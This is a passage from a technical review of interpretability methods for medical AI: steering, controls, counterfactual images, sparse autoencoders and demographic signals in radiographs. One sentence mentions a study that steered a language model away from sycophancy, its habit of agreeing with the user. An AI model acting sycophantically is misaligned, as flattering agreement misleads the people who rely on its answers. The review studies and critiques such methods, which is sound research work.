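Steering changes the vectors inside a running model instead of the image. After finding a direction for each of 41 findings in Harrison.Rad 1.5, Mall and colleagues took cases without the finding and added

Δ = strength × s × d

to the model's vector at every token. Here d is the finding's direction, with length 1, and s is the average length of the model's vectors. They used strengths of −1, 1 and 2, and measured how the logit of the first piece of the finding's name changed.

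These are large steps. At a strength of 1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation vector, so if the two are at right angles, their sum points 45 degrees away from the original activation.

Subtracting the direction lowered the logit for all 41 findings. Adding it raised the logit at both strengths for only 8 of the 17 chest findings and 11 of the 24 musculoskeletal ones. The table gives some examples. Its last column is half the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting, which isolates the part that depends on the sign of the step.

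| Finding | Probe AUROC | Subtracted | Added (strength 1) | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tissue swelling | 0.907 | −10.07 | +11.41 | 10.74 |
| Fracture | 0.800 | −8.86 | +1.54 | 5.20 |
| Pacemaker | 0.956 | −2.18 | +5.86 | 4.02 |
| Loose body in a joint | 0.999 | −3.89 | −3.75 | 0.07 |
| Ankylosis (a fused joint) | 0.915 | −9.91 | −9.74 | 0.09 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.776 | −2.01 | −3.20 | −0.60 |
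| Bone cyst | 0.985 | −4.40 | −7.39 | −1.50 |

The result for soft tissue swelling is consistent with the model using the direction. For ankylosis, the logit fell by almost 10 whichever way the step went. Mall and colleagues call such directions "subtractive" and consider them reliable for detecting and suppressing a finding. The evidence for suppression is weak, because a large disturbance in any direction might lower the logit of a specific medical word. Steps a tenth as large would help distinguish the two explanations.

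A high probe score does not guarantee that adding the direction will raise the logit. For bone cysts, the probe's AUROC was 0.985, but adding the direction lowered the logit by 7.39, more than subtracting it did. Across all the findings, separability did not consistently predict whether a direction worked both ways. The directions that did had a higher average AUROC than the others among chest findings (0.93 against 0.82), but a lower one among musculoskeletal findings (0.87 against 0.92).

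One reason may be that, as with CAVs, the best direction for reading a property is often a poor one for changing it. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to make three models name the wrong colour for an object in a photograph. In two of them, steering with the raw probe direction succeeded in only 3.7% of attempts. The difference of means that Mall and colleagues used avoids some of this problem, but it is still affected by findings that occur together.

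The logit of one word is also a poor measure of whether the model reports a diagnosis. The first token of "bone cyst" may be just "bone", which begins many other phrases. Logits matter only relative to each other, so raising every word's logit by 2 does not change the model's choice of words. And "pneumothorax" becomes more likely whether the model is reporting one or writing "no pneumothorax". Mall and colleagues say that anyone who wants to induce a finding should check the text the model writes. A convincing test would count how many of the steered reports assert the finding and check whether the rest of each report stays the same.

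### Steering needs controls

Mall and colleagues report no random-direction controls for these experiments. Such controls add vectors of the same length in directions unrelated to the finding, to measure how much of an effect comes from adding any vector of that length.

Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, asked three models whether children's chest radiographs showed pneumonia, and steered each model along a "pneumonia" direction. They also tried 20 random directions and a direction built from phrases that mean "yes" and "no", without any medical content.

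Steering MedGemma along the pneumonia direction raised its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct, from 0.58 to 0.87. The "yes" direction also raised it to 0.87, so steering had mostly made the model more willing to answer yes. When Farina and colleagues used separate images to choose a cut-off for each condition, MedGemma scored 0.89 without steering and between 0.88 and 0.90 with it. In a second model, CheXOne, all steered results fell within or near the range for random directions.

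Steering did improve the third model, NV-Reason, after the cut-offs had been set, raising its score from 0.77 to 0.86 with a direction built from text and to 0.87 with one built from images. But 390 of the 624 test radiographs showed pneumonia, so always answering yes would also score 0.77. Steering therefore helped a model that had been close to useless in this yes-or-no format, and whether it would improve a model that already worked is less clear.

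Random directions are a fairly easy control to beat, because in a space with many dimensions they are almost at right angles to the real one. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, steered a language model away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. None of 320 random directions matched the effect of the real one. They then rebuilt the direction 320 times from the same pairs of examples, each time choosing at random which member of each pair counted as positive. Four of these directions had a larger effect than the real one, which therefore failed the strict significance test.

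This second control may be too strict. A quarter of the rebuilt directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real direction, and the four that outperformed it all had similarities above 0.8. They worked largely because they still resembled it. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing these similarities with the result so that readers can see what the control removed.

Directions for other concepts make a useful third comparison. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested whether steering could make language models perform a particular task. In one model, the direction for the right task had a larger effect than a random direction (0.54 versus 0.18), but a smaller effect than three other structured directions (0.61 to 0.67). The equivalent test for Harrison.Rad 1.5 would be to add the direction for scoliosis and see whether the logit for "fracture"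 rises as much as it does with the fracture direction.

### Readable errors that steering did not fix

Steering might correct a model that encodes a danger but fails to report it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability without actionability*, using 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. A probe on the vectors of Qwen 2.5 7B, a general language model, detected hazards with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 65 of the 144 (45%).

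The gap is probably smaller than it looks. A better program for recognising urgent advice in the replies raised the 45% to 73%, and an AUROC can't be subtracted from a sensitivity. Physicians also wrote half of the messages for the study, including 132 of the 144 hazards, while the other half were real messages from patients. A probe that recognised only whether a physician or a patient had written a message would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Scoring the probe separately on each half would show how much it had detected beyond who wrote the message.

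Basu and colleagues then steered the model along the direction from missed to detected hazards. At a strength of 1, this corrected 5 of the 79 missed hazards and lost 5 of the 65 detected ones, while a random direction corrected 7 and lost 7. At a strength of 10, it corrected 19 and lost only 4. They had no random control at that strength, but at a strength of 5 the real direction had a net gain of 10 hazards, while a random one had a net loss of 6. So the direction probably influences the replies. But the results cover only patients with a hazard, so a direction that made the model urge everyone to go to hospital would do well on both counts.

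They also tested Steerling-8B, a language model designed to pass its computation through named medical concepts. Switching off the concepts most associated with a hazard corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards, while switching off random concepts corrected 26, so the concepts' names did not predict what changing them would do. Both interventions also made the model miss more than half of the hazards it had detected.

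Removing a direction tests whether a model needs it. The usual method is to subtract a vector's component along the direction d:

h − (h · d)d

For patient A in the six-patient example, removing (1, 0) turns (4, 1) into (0, 1). Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, applied the same removal to a language model that answered medical exam questions. The direction marked cases where the model reasoned its way to a wrong answer on a question it usually got right. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing ten random directions raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points.

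The model therefore depended on the direction, but none of 29 ways of steering reliably improved its answers. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with the computation that produces correct answers, so changing it does as much harm as good. The signal was also weak. The probe was 71.6% accurate, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common category.

### Moving a chest radiograph along a concept vector

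A researcher can edit the image instead of the model's vectors, then run the unchanged model on the edited image. This counterfactual image should differ from the original in only one feature.

A simple way to make a counterfactual image is to combine a CAV with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a vector and then redraws the image from that vector. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) trained each CAV on 250 chest radiographs with a finding and 250 without it. They added the CAV to a patient's vector to exaggerate the finding or subtracted it to reduce the finding, then redrew the image. With the CAV for an enlarged heart, the heart in the redrawn images visibly grew and shrank.

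To check whether the right part of the image had changed, they compared the changed area with a box drawn around the finding. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover, so 1 is a perfect match. The table compares the averaged CAVs from one collection with Latent Shift, an earlier method that follows a classifier's gradient through the same kind of latent space.

| Finding | Concept vector | Latent Shift |
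|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.363 | 0.286 |
| Mass | 0.064 | 0.141 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.050 | 0.143 |
| Atelectasis | 0.039 | 0.096 |
| Nodule | 0.0004 | 0.009 |

The CAV method did better than Latent Shift for the enlarged heart and worse for everything else. That success depended on the data, because the CAV from a second collection scored 0.219. Maksudov and colleagues say the method probably failed elsewhere because the autoencoder redraws small details poorly and because a nodule can be anywhere in the lungs, whereas the heart is always in roughly the same place. Adding one fixed vector can't place a nodule in a different spot for each patient.

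These images illustrate what typically distinguishes radiographs with a given label. They don't show what a classifier uses, because the autoencoder learned only to reproduce radiographs and the CAV came from the autoencoder's latent space. To test a classifier, someone would have to feed it the altered images and measure its response.

As *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out, it can be hard to tell whether a generated image reflects the classifier or what the generator has learned a typical case looks like. Researchers have therefore developed checks on the generator. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) apply three of them to a newer generator called RadCF. Asking for no change should return the original image, as should changing a feature and then changing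 it back. Separate classifiers should also confirm that the intended feature changed and the others did not.

The last check is hard to pass. When Xing and colleagues changed the direction from which the X-ray beam appeared to have passed through the chest, a separate classifier recognised the new view in 99.6% of the images, but another classifier found the original effusion status in only 72.6%. Some of the mismatches may be classifier errors. In the rest, the edit also changed the signs of effusion, and someone using the images to audit an effusion detector could easily mistake the result for an effect of the view.

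### A melanoma generator with seven controls

Rahman and colleagues tested a whole audit of this kind on classifiers for which they already knew the correct answers. Their image generator is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. It produces images of skin lesions at 128 × 128 pixels, and seven settings control the signs on a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma: pigment network, blue-whitish veil, vascular structures, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures (areas where the lesion has faded).

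The large image collection used to train the generator had no labels for these signs, so another network generated the labels. A second network, trained separately on expert labels, checked whether each setting worked.

At first, about 80% of the generator's images had an average colour outside the range that covers 99% of real lesions, because the average of the starting noise largely determined the colour of the finished image. Adjusting the noise average cut that share to between 7% and 13%. The correction mattered for the audit because changing only the colour of a generated lesion moved the melanoma logit by 0.8 to 2.5 on average.

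To measure the effect of a sign, Rahman and colleagues raised its setting from 0 to 1 and kept the other six settings, the noise pattern and the target colour fixed. The effect is the average change in the classifier's logit. They repeated this from four starting points: the settings of real benign lesions, those of real melanomas, and an artificial prototype of each.

Only four settings, those for pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures, raised their own sign more than any other setting did. These four also changed other signs. For example, raising the pigmentation setting increased pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and the blue-whitish veil by 7.2, as measured by the second network. A classifier's response to the pigmentation setting therefore can't be attributed to pigmentation alone.

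### The control that failed

Before the first run, Rahman and colleagues wrote down a rule for deciding whether the audit was valid. They trained one classifier to recognise pigmentation and another to recognise the veil, using the top and bottom quarters of images by label. For each classifier, the audit had to identify the sign it was trained to recognise as the largest positive effect from at least three of the four starting points. The audit passed for pigmentation but failed from all four starting points for the veil, so it was not valid under their rule.

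The failure was largely due to the control. Veils are so rare that the label was close to zero for nearly every image, and only 41 of 33,126 images had a label of 0.5 or more. The top and bottom quarters differed by 0.33 standard deviations in the veil label but by 1.22 in vascular structures, so the classifier had probably learned to recognise blood vessels. In the audit, vascular structures and pigmentation had the largest effects, at 4.9 logits each, while the veil had an effect of only 1.2. The generator may also have contributed to the failure, since its veil setting did not control the veil well.

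TCAV passed the same faulty control. Its example images came from the same labels as the classifier's training images, so the CAV and the classifier conflated the same things.

Rahman and colleagues then built better controls for the four settings that worked. They paired each image that had a high label for a sign with one that had a low label for it, the same diagnosis and similar labels for the other six signs. Within the pairs, the target sign differed by at least 2.1 standard deviations, and no other sign differed by more than 0.16. They trained four classifiers for each sign. The audit identified the right sign in all 16 classifiers, and their TCAV program did so in 11.

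This is good evidence that the audit can find what a classifier has learned, though the 16 classifiers are not independent tests. The four classifiers for each sign learned from the same pairs, so the result concerns four signs. The same network had also labelled the images for both the generator and the controls. When Rahman and colleagues relabelled the images with the second network, the audit passed all 12 tests for pigment network, vascular structures and pigmentation. There were too few pairs to test regression structures.

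The comparison is unfair to TCAV because each method had its own criterion for passing, and in two of the three network designs, one of the two TCAV layers allowed only scores of 0 or 1. However, all four vision transformers among the controls failed the TCAV test, and this scoring limit doesn't apply to them.

A simple regression of the logit on the seven signs also gave the right answer in all 16 controls. That does not make it safe, because pairing the images removes most of the correlation between signs, which is what makes regression unreliable. The signs do occur together in the images that melanoma classifiers learn from.

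### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

An audit also has to avoid false positives. Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, which leave nothing about melanoma to learn. In 13% of the tests on these classifiers, a setting still had a statistically significant positive effect. Under the rule used for the matched controls, four of the 18 would have counted as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment network detector.

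As with TCAV, a significant result shows only that the model's response is consistent, and almost any network responds consistently to a visible change in an image.

Differences in scale had hidden the problem at first. The largest effect in the original shuffled-label classifier was 0.09 logits, compared with a typical value of 4 for melanoma classifiers, but the shuffled-label classifier's logits also varied little between real images. When Rahman and colleagues divided each effect by the standard deviation of the classifier's logits, the shuffled-label classifier's largest effect reached almost half the typical melanoma value.

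They then calculated how far the effect of the target sign exceeded the next largest effect, in the same units. This margin was larger than in any shuffled-label classifier for all eight pigment network controls, all eight vascular controls and seven of the eight pigmentation controls. For regression structures it was close to zero, so the four passes for that sign are weak evidence. They chose this measure after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new classifiers.

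### What the melanoma classifiers responded to

Raising the pigmentation setting increased the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on the main collection, by 3.12 on average, and in all six trained on a different collection, by 4.01. An increase of 3.12 would raise a predicted melanoma probability from 5% to 54%. Regression structures had a clear effect in the classifiers trained on the main collection, but the effect mostly disappeared in those trained on the other.

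The pigmentation effect, in units of each classifier's own spread, averaged 1.01 in the six original melanoma classifiers and 0.23 in the shuffled-label ones. The two ranges overlapped, however, and one of the six melanoma classifiers fell below 0.88, the 95th percentile of the shuffled-label classifiers.

Because the pigmentation setting also changed the veil and the colour, Rahman and colleagues estimated how much each change contributed. The veil accounted for at most 18% of the effect. Colour contributed about as much as pigmentation did, and most of the variation in the logits remained unexplained. In 31 image series where pigmentation increased more than any other sign, the logit still rose by about 2. The classifiers therefore probably respond to pigmentation, but pigmentation accounts for only part of the 3.12.

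Vascular structures had the largest coefficient in the regression on real images for all six original classifiers, but raising the vascular setting increased the logit by only 0.29 on average. Here the side effects instead cancelled part of the response, because the setting also reduced other signs that the classifiers associate with melanoma. An audit that reported only the total change in the logit would have missed that the classifiers use blood vessels.

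Changing the setting for pigment network had almost no effect on the melanoma classifiers, even though an atypical network is one of the checklist's major criteria. Image blur does not fully explain this, because the matched controls responded strongly to the same setting at the same resolution. But all these classifiers learned from 128-pixel images, and a classifier trained on full-size photographs might use finer patterns.

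No dermatologist rated the generated images. The setting called "pigment network" might add an ordinary network, which a good classifier should ignore, instead of the atypical kind that suggests melanoma. The output of the neural network used to judge the settings does not rule this out, because its AUROC for telling atypical pigment networks from typical ones was only 0.58 on 200 images from another hospital.

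## Finding concepts without a list prepared in advance

The melanoma audit could test only the seven signs that its image generator had settings for. CAVs have a similar limit, because someone has to think of a concept and collect examples before testing it. If nobody thinks of chest tubes, TCAV won't show that a pneumothorax detector responds to them. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a form of experimenter bias and adds that in fields such as biology the relevant concepts may be hard to define.

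Researchers can instead use an algorithm to find recurring directions in the activation vectors, then name them afterwards. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder.

### One vector as two active features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that a researcher trains on the activation vectors of a frozen model. It rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The encoder calculates how active each feature is:

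z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

Here h is the activation vector, Wₑ holds one row of weights per feature, bₑ is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results:

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The columns of W_d are the directions, and together they form the dictionary. Training looks for the weights that minimise

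‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zₖ

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is small when ĥ is close to the original vector. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

Suppose that the vectors have two numbers, the dictionary has three features and the constants are zero. The encoder receives the vector (4.6, 0.8):

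| Feature | Direction | Encoder weights | Weighted sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −3.8 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 1 | 1 |

The decoder computes 4 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.6, 0.8), which rebuilds the vector exactly with two active features. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Features 1 and 2 could also rebuild the vector, with activations of 4.6 and 0.8, but the loss would be 0.54. Lowering the original activations from 4 and 1 to 3.97 and 0.97 makes the copy slightly imperfect, but the smaller penalty brings the loss down to 0.497.

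Some sparse autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. The copy loses some information either way. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* an R² of up to 0.941 between copies and originals. In the best case, ten features recovered 87.8% of the original vectors' performance on later tasks.

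### Singular vectors and clusters

A sparse autoencoder can have more features than there are numbers in the vector, and their directions can lie at any angle to each other. Singular value decomposition, which Graziani and colleagues start from, gives at most one direction per number, all at right angles to each other, so it could not return both feature 1 and feature 3 from the example.

The method places the activation vectors side by side in a matrix Φ and factors it as Φ = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are the directions, and the values in Σ measure how much of the data each direction accounts for, much as in PCA. Graziani and colleagues then re-rank the directions by their effect on the output. For each image, they multiply its position along a direction by the derivative of the class output along that direction, then compare the average product for the class with the average for other classes.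 This ranking favours directions that matter for the prediction, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns only to reconstruct the vectors.

A direction can still mix unrelated things. In a network trained on everyday photographs, the leading direction for "police van" responded to both vehicle parts and dogs. Graziani and colleagues clustered the images that lay furthest along this direction and used each cluster's average vector as a new concept vector. The new vectors separated the graphics on the vans from dog fur.

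The researchers showed 30 people sets of five image segments, four from one concept and one from another. Participants picked the odd one out 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers set to zero the weights most closely linked to each class's five leading directions, accuracy on validation images fell from 76.2% to 67.6%. Zeroing random weights lowered it only to 73.4%, so the directions affect the network's predictions. None of the images were medical, though. People can recognise dog fur without training, but an unfamiliar texture in a tissue slide may puzzle even a pathologist.

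### How features get their names

A newly learned feature is identified only by a number. To name it, a clinician or a language model that accepts images can look at the cases that activate it most strongly and describe what they share. If the model under study places images and text in the same space, software can instead compare the feature's direction with the vectors of medical terms and choose the term with the highest cosine similarity. This automated method is quick, but it always returns a name, even if no term in the vocabulary fits.

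The cases that activate a feature most strongly may share several traits. If the top 20 radiographs all show a pneumothorax and a chest tube, for example, you can't tell from them whether the feature responds to the air, the tube or both. The person naming the feature needs to check its activations for untreated pneumothoraces, and for tubes in patients whose lungs have fully re-expanded.

The images that activate a feature most strongly can also be unusual. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tissue feature for pale staining that may be most active on empty slides. They tested each feature's name by giving a language model only the name and asking it which of a set of new images activated the feature. Half of the images did, so guessing would give an F1 score of about 50%.

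For tissue images, names based on the most extreme cases scored 63.6%, while names based on a wider range of active cases scored up to 69.9%. Also showing the language model random images with low activation made no detectable difference. Pairs of generated images meant to differ only in the feature lowered the score to 60.5%, although they helped with synthetic faces, where a hat or glasses are easy to remove. The correct labels for known facial traits scored 88.2% on the same kind of test. The names for tissue features are therefore informative, but many are too inaccurate to use without checking.

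### Masses and calcifications in mammograms

Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, applied a sparse autoencoder to Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms paired with radiology reports. The model's last layer holds 2,048 numbers at each image position, and the autoencoder rewrites them using a dictionary of 16,384 features. Nakka used about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients, with labels for masses and suspicious calcifications.

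Nakka ranked the features by their average activation in images with a finding, and separately in images without it. Keeping only the top ten from each list almost restored the original AUROC in several tests, and setting more than ten to zero made the AUROC drop sharply. The classifier's output therefore depends on these features as a group. But the ranking favours features that are highly active in general, and removing those disturbs the vectors most. A fairer control would remove features that are equally active but unrelated to the finding.

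The features often did not mark the lesion. Nakka scored from 0 to 1 how well each feature's active area matched the boxes around the findings. The top ten features averaged 0.17 for masses and 0.11 for calcifications. The highest-ranked calcification feature scored 0.256, but the next three scored below 0.01.

One feature responded to the background and was active whether or not there were calcifications. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model partly relies on the background. Activity alone can't establish that, because the last layer may give the feature almost no weight. Setting that feature to zero would directly test whether the model relies on it.

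### Brain tumours in four groups of patients

In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) examined networks that outline structures on brain MRI scans. They trained the same network design separately on scans from healthy people, adults with glioma (a type of brain tumour), children with glioma, and patients with glioma from sub-Saharan Africa. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to each network and used software to describe each feature with measurements such as its depth in the brain and the share of its activation inside each part of the tumour.

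Ahmed and colleagues compared two networks at a time by pairing their features one to one. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder weights and directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The network for adult glioma shared 58.9% of its features with the children's network, 43.2% with the sub-Saharan African one and 36.1% with the healthy one.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many features two networks trained on the same patients would share. The groups also ranged in size from 1,251 scans of adults with glioma to 60 scans from sub-Saharan Africa. Some of the overlap may come from shared starting weights, since separately trained networks normally have unrelated coordinates.

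Steering the model by amplifying its most active features recovered between 60% and 71% of the 60 worst cases in each glioma group. Most of these features represented background, and amplifying them suppressed false tumour areas.

Ahmed and colleagues also used the adult network on children's scans, where it marked too large an area as oedema (swelling around the tumour). They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the sum of the two areas. Lowering the activations of the oedema features raised the Dice score for oedema from 39.4% to 74.2%. A standard clean-up step that filters the disconnected regions in an outline gave a score of 60.0%.

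The features clearly affect the output, whereas steering random features changed little in a separate test on the adult network. But 74.2% is probably a best case, because the researchers tried a wide range of steering strengths on scans for which they had the true outlines. A hospital would have to choose the strength without those outlines. The gain was also much smaller when the children's network outlined adult tumours. Amplifying the oedema features then raised the average Dice score over all classes from 70.6% to 71.4%.

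### CT features compared with radiology reports

In *MEDCONCEPT*, Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026) automatically named features of Merlin, a model that places abdominal CT scans and text in the same space. They gave each feature the closest term from a vocabulary based on the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical terms. They then used MedGemma as a judge to compare the 25 most active terms for each scan with the patient's radiology report.

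The reports supported a median of about 30% to 35% of the terms in one collection but fewer than 10% in the other, where MedGemma classed more than 80% as contradicted or unsupported. Haque and colleagues point out that reports omit many normal and secondary findings, so an unsupported term may still be correct.

A supported term may also reveal little about the patient, since "liver" would fit almost any abdominal report. Comparing each scan's terms with another patient's report would show how much of the agreement is specific to the patient. The test would still show only whether the names fit the scans, not whether the features affect Merlin's predictions.

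### A dictionary for intensive care

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, built a dictionary of patterns, called features, that develop over time. Their main example came from a network that predicts death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care data. The data covered 28,626 stays and 135 variables, including vital signs, blood tests and drugs. Each feature combines up to three main variables with the periods when the pattern is active. A language model named the features. One feature combines slow capillary refill, high lactate and a drug that raises blood pressure, which together suggest shock.

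Of the 1,280 features, 479 were active in more than 1% of stays. Of these, 385 had a statistically significant association with death, 223 with higher odds of death and 162 with lower odds. The strength of each association was measured by the odds ratio, which is the odds of death when a feature is active divided by the odds when it is not. The shock feature had an odds ratio of 6.63. If none of the 479 features were related to death, about 24 would still pass such a test by chance, so most of the associations are probably real.

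They do not show that the network uses the features. As with the support devices in the pneumonia example, a feature may be associated with death only because it accompanies something else. For instance, an insulin feature might be active mostly in patients with acidosis (too much acid in the blood), who die more often. Its odds ratio would then be above 1 even if removing the feature changed none of the network's predictions.

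Yeo and colleagues therefore tested separately, in 500 patients, how removing features affected the network's output. Removing the 26 features that their method ranked highest for a patient changed the predicted probability of death by an average of 0.170. Removing 26 of the same patient's selected features in random order changed it by 0.099. This is good evidence that the ranking finds influential features, but because the test removed features in groups, it does not establish that the network uses each of the 385.

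Four experienced clinicians rated 30 of the names, and their averages ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. But they agreed only weakly on individual names, with a weighted kappa between 0.11 and 0.47 for pairs of raters, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some objected to specific names such as "cardiogenic shock" for features whose variables could not distinguish one type of shock from another. The clinicians saw the same cases as the language model, along with the odds ratio, so their ratings show that most names fit that evidence but don't test whether the names predict which new patients activate a feature.

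Explanations based on features are persuasive largely because of the features' names. Yeo and colleagues had a language model write explanations for individual patients, using either the features or ordinary importance scores for single measurements. Another language model and a panel of clinicians mostly preferred the explanations based on features for their reasoning about clinical concepts. Without the names, those explanations no longer had a clear advantage.

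### A general vocabulary for tissue slides

Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, avoid the naming step with a method called SCOPE. It uses a fixed dictionary of 989 terms that was prepared in advance, but not for a particular diagnosis. Software extracted the terms from the captions of pathology teaching videos.

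A vision-language model gives each term a vector cₖ. SCOPE then writes a slide's pooled vector as a combination of about 25 terms, with positive weights uₖ and a sparsity penalty like the one above. If w is the list of weights in the classifier's last layer, term k contributes

uₖ(cₖ · w)

to the logit. The contributions add up exactly to the logit once the bias and a remainder for whatever the terms miss are included.

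This describes the classifier's calculation, so it is better evidence that the classifier uses a feature than an association between the feature and the outcome. But each feature's contribution depends on which other features are in the dictionary. For the vector (4.6, 0.8) from the earlier example and a classifier with weights (1, 0), features 1 and 3 contribute 4 and 0.6 to the logit. Without feature 3 in the dictionary, feature 1 would contribute the full 4.6.

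Lazard and colleagues tested SCOPE on 11 tumour classes for which a pathologist had approved a short description based on the literature. They used one language model prompt to turn the leading terms into a description and another to score how well it matched the approved one. The average F1 score was 0.50, compared with 0.09 for random terms. A related method that used plain cosine similarity with all 989 terms and no sparsity penalty scored only 0.11, because many unrelated terms have similar vectors. A pathologist's grades for 47 of the descriptions correlated strongly with the automatic scores (r = 0.87).

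The score measures how well an explanation agrees with known pathology, which can differ from how accurately it describes the classifier. If a classifier relied on the colour of the stain, a correct explanation would score badly. Replacing the vision-language model with either of two others sharply lowered the F1 score, to 0.27 or 0.22, even though the classifiers still had AUROCs above 0.86.

The most common error was using a term that doesn't apply to the organ. For head and neck cancers linked to the human papillomavirus, SCOPE's description included a pattern typical of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Missing terms were also a problem, and F1 rose by five points on average when Lazard and colleagues added those that the reference descriptions required. This wouldn't work for a pattern that pathologists have not yet named, because there would be no term to add.

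### Which features come back in a second run

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, so a second run may produce a different dictionary. The five medical studies checked this, and the names and effects of their features, to very different degrees:

| Study | Clinician check | Test of the effect on the output | Repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakka | None | Kept or removed the top features | None |
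| Ahmed and colleagues | None | Steered features, with random features as a control | Compared patient groups, not repeat runs |
| Haque and colleagues | None | None | None |
| Yeo and colleagues | Four clinicians rated 30 names | Removed features, with random order as a control | Three full runs |
| Lazard and colleagues | One pathologist graded 47 descriptions | Calculated each term's contribution to the logit | Five classifiers with the same fixed terms |

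When Yeo and colleagues matched features from different runs, 77% of the pairs shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2% of random pairs. But the activations of matched features had a correlation of only 0.41 across patients. A second run might therefore produce another feature that looks like acidosis but is most active in different patients. This matters if a clinician wants to use a feature to select patients for a study.

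Studies outside medicine suggest that a sparse autoencoder's settings greatly affect how many of its features recur. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features recurred when the autoencoder kept 64 active at a time, 56% when it kept 128, and almost none when it kept 256.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the vectors and preserve the model's predictions. The others have little effect individually, but groups of them can cover the same part of the latent space in every run. For example, one run might describe a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both pairs can describe every point in the plane, but a name given to a direction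 in the first run doesn't exactly fit either direction in the second.

Training several dictionaries is the most direct way to find stable features, but it may not always be necessary. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that six statistics from a single run predicted, with an AUROC of 0.869, which features would recur in other runs. The AUROC was 0.610 when the prediction used only how often a feature was active. A medical team would still need a few repeat runs to confirm that the same statistics work for its own model.

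## Finding hospital, scanner and demographic signals

An analyst can train a probe or colour a map using labels other than diagnoses. If the records include them, these labels can be the hospital or scanner that produced each image, the X-ray view, or the patient's sex, age or race. A high probe score means that the vectors hold a signal that a classifier could use as a shortcut, but it takes another test to show whether the classifier does.

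### Race and sex in chest radiographs

In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues showed that neural networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from chest radiographs and other scans, an ability radiologists are not known to have. According to *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, differences in age or tissue density did not explain the result. The networks still succeeded on images so degraded that experts could no longer recognise them as medical scans.

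Gichoya and colleagues also froze a network trained to detect disease and replaced its last layer with one trained to predict race. The new layer succeeded, and they concluded that disease detectors are at risk of using race in their decisions.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) re-examined this conclusion in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, using the same 127,118 radiographs from CheXpert and 183,207 from MIMIC-CXR. They point out that the new layer learns its own weights, so its success shows only that the vector contains information about race. The disease output may weight the same numbers differently and not use that information, just as the triage output in the six-patient example did not use the effusion.

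Differences in a model's predictions are more direct evidence of harm. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reported that classifiers were more likely to call ill patients healthy if they belonged to under-served groups. However, racial groups in chest X-ray datasets also differ in other ways. In CheXpert, 41% of scans from White patients were labelled with pleural effusion, compared with 33% of those from Black patients, who were also five to eight years younger on average.

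Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images with replacement to balance the groups' sizes, ages and disease rates. This removed some, but not all, of the difference in true and false positive rates between groups.

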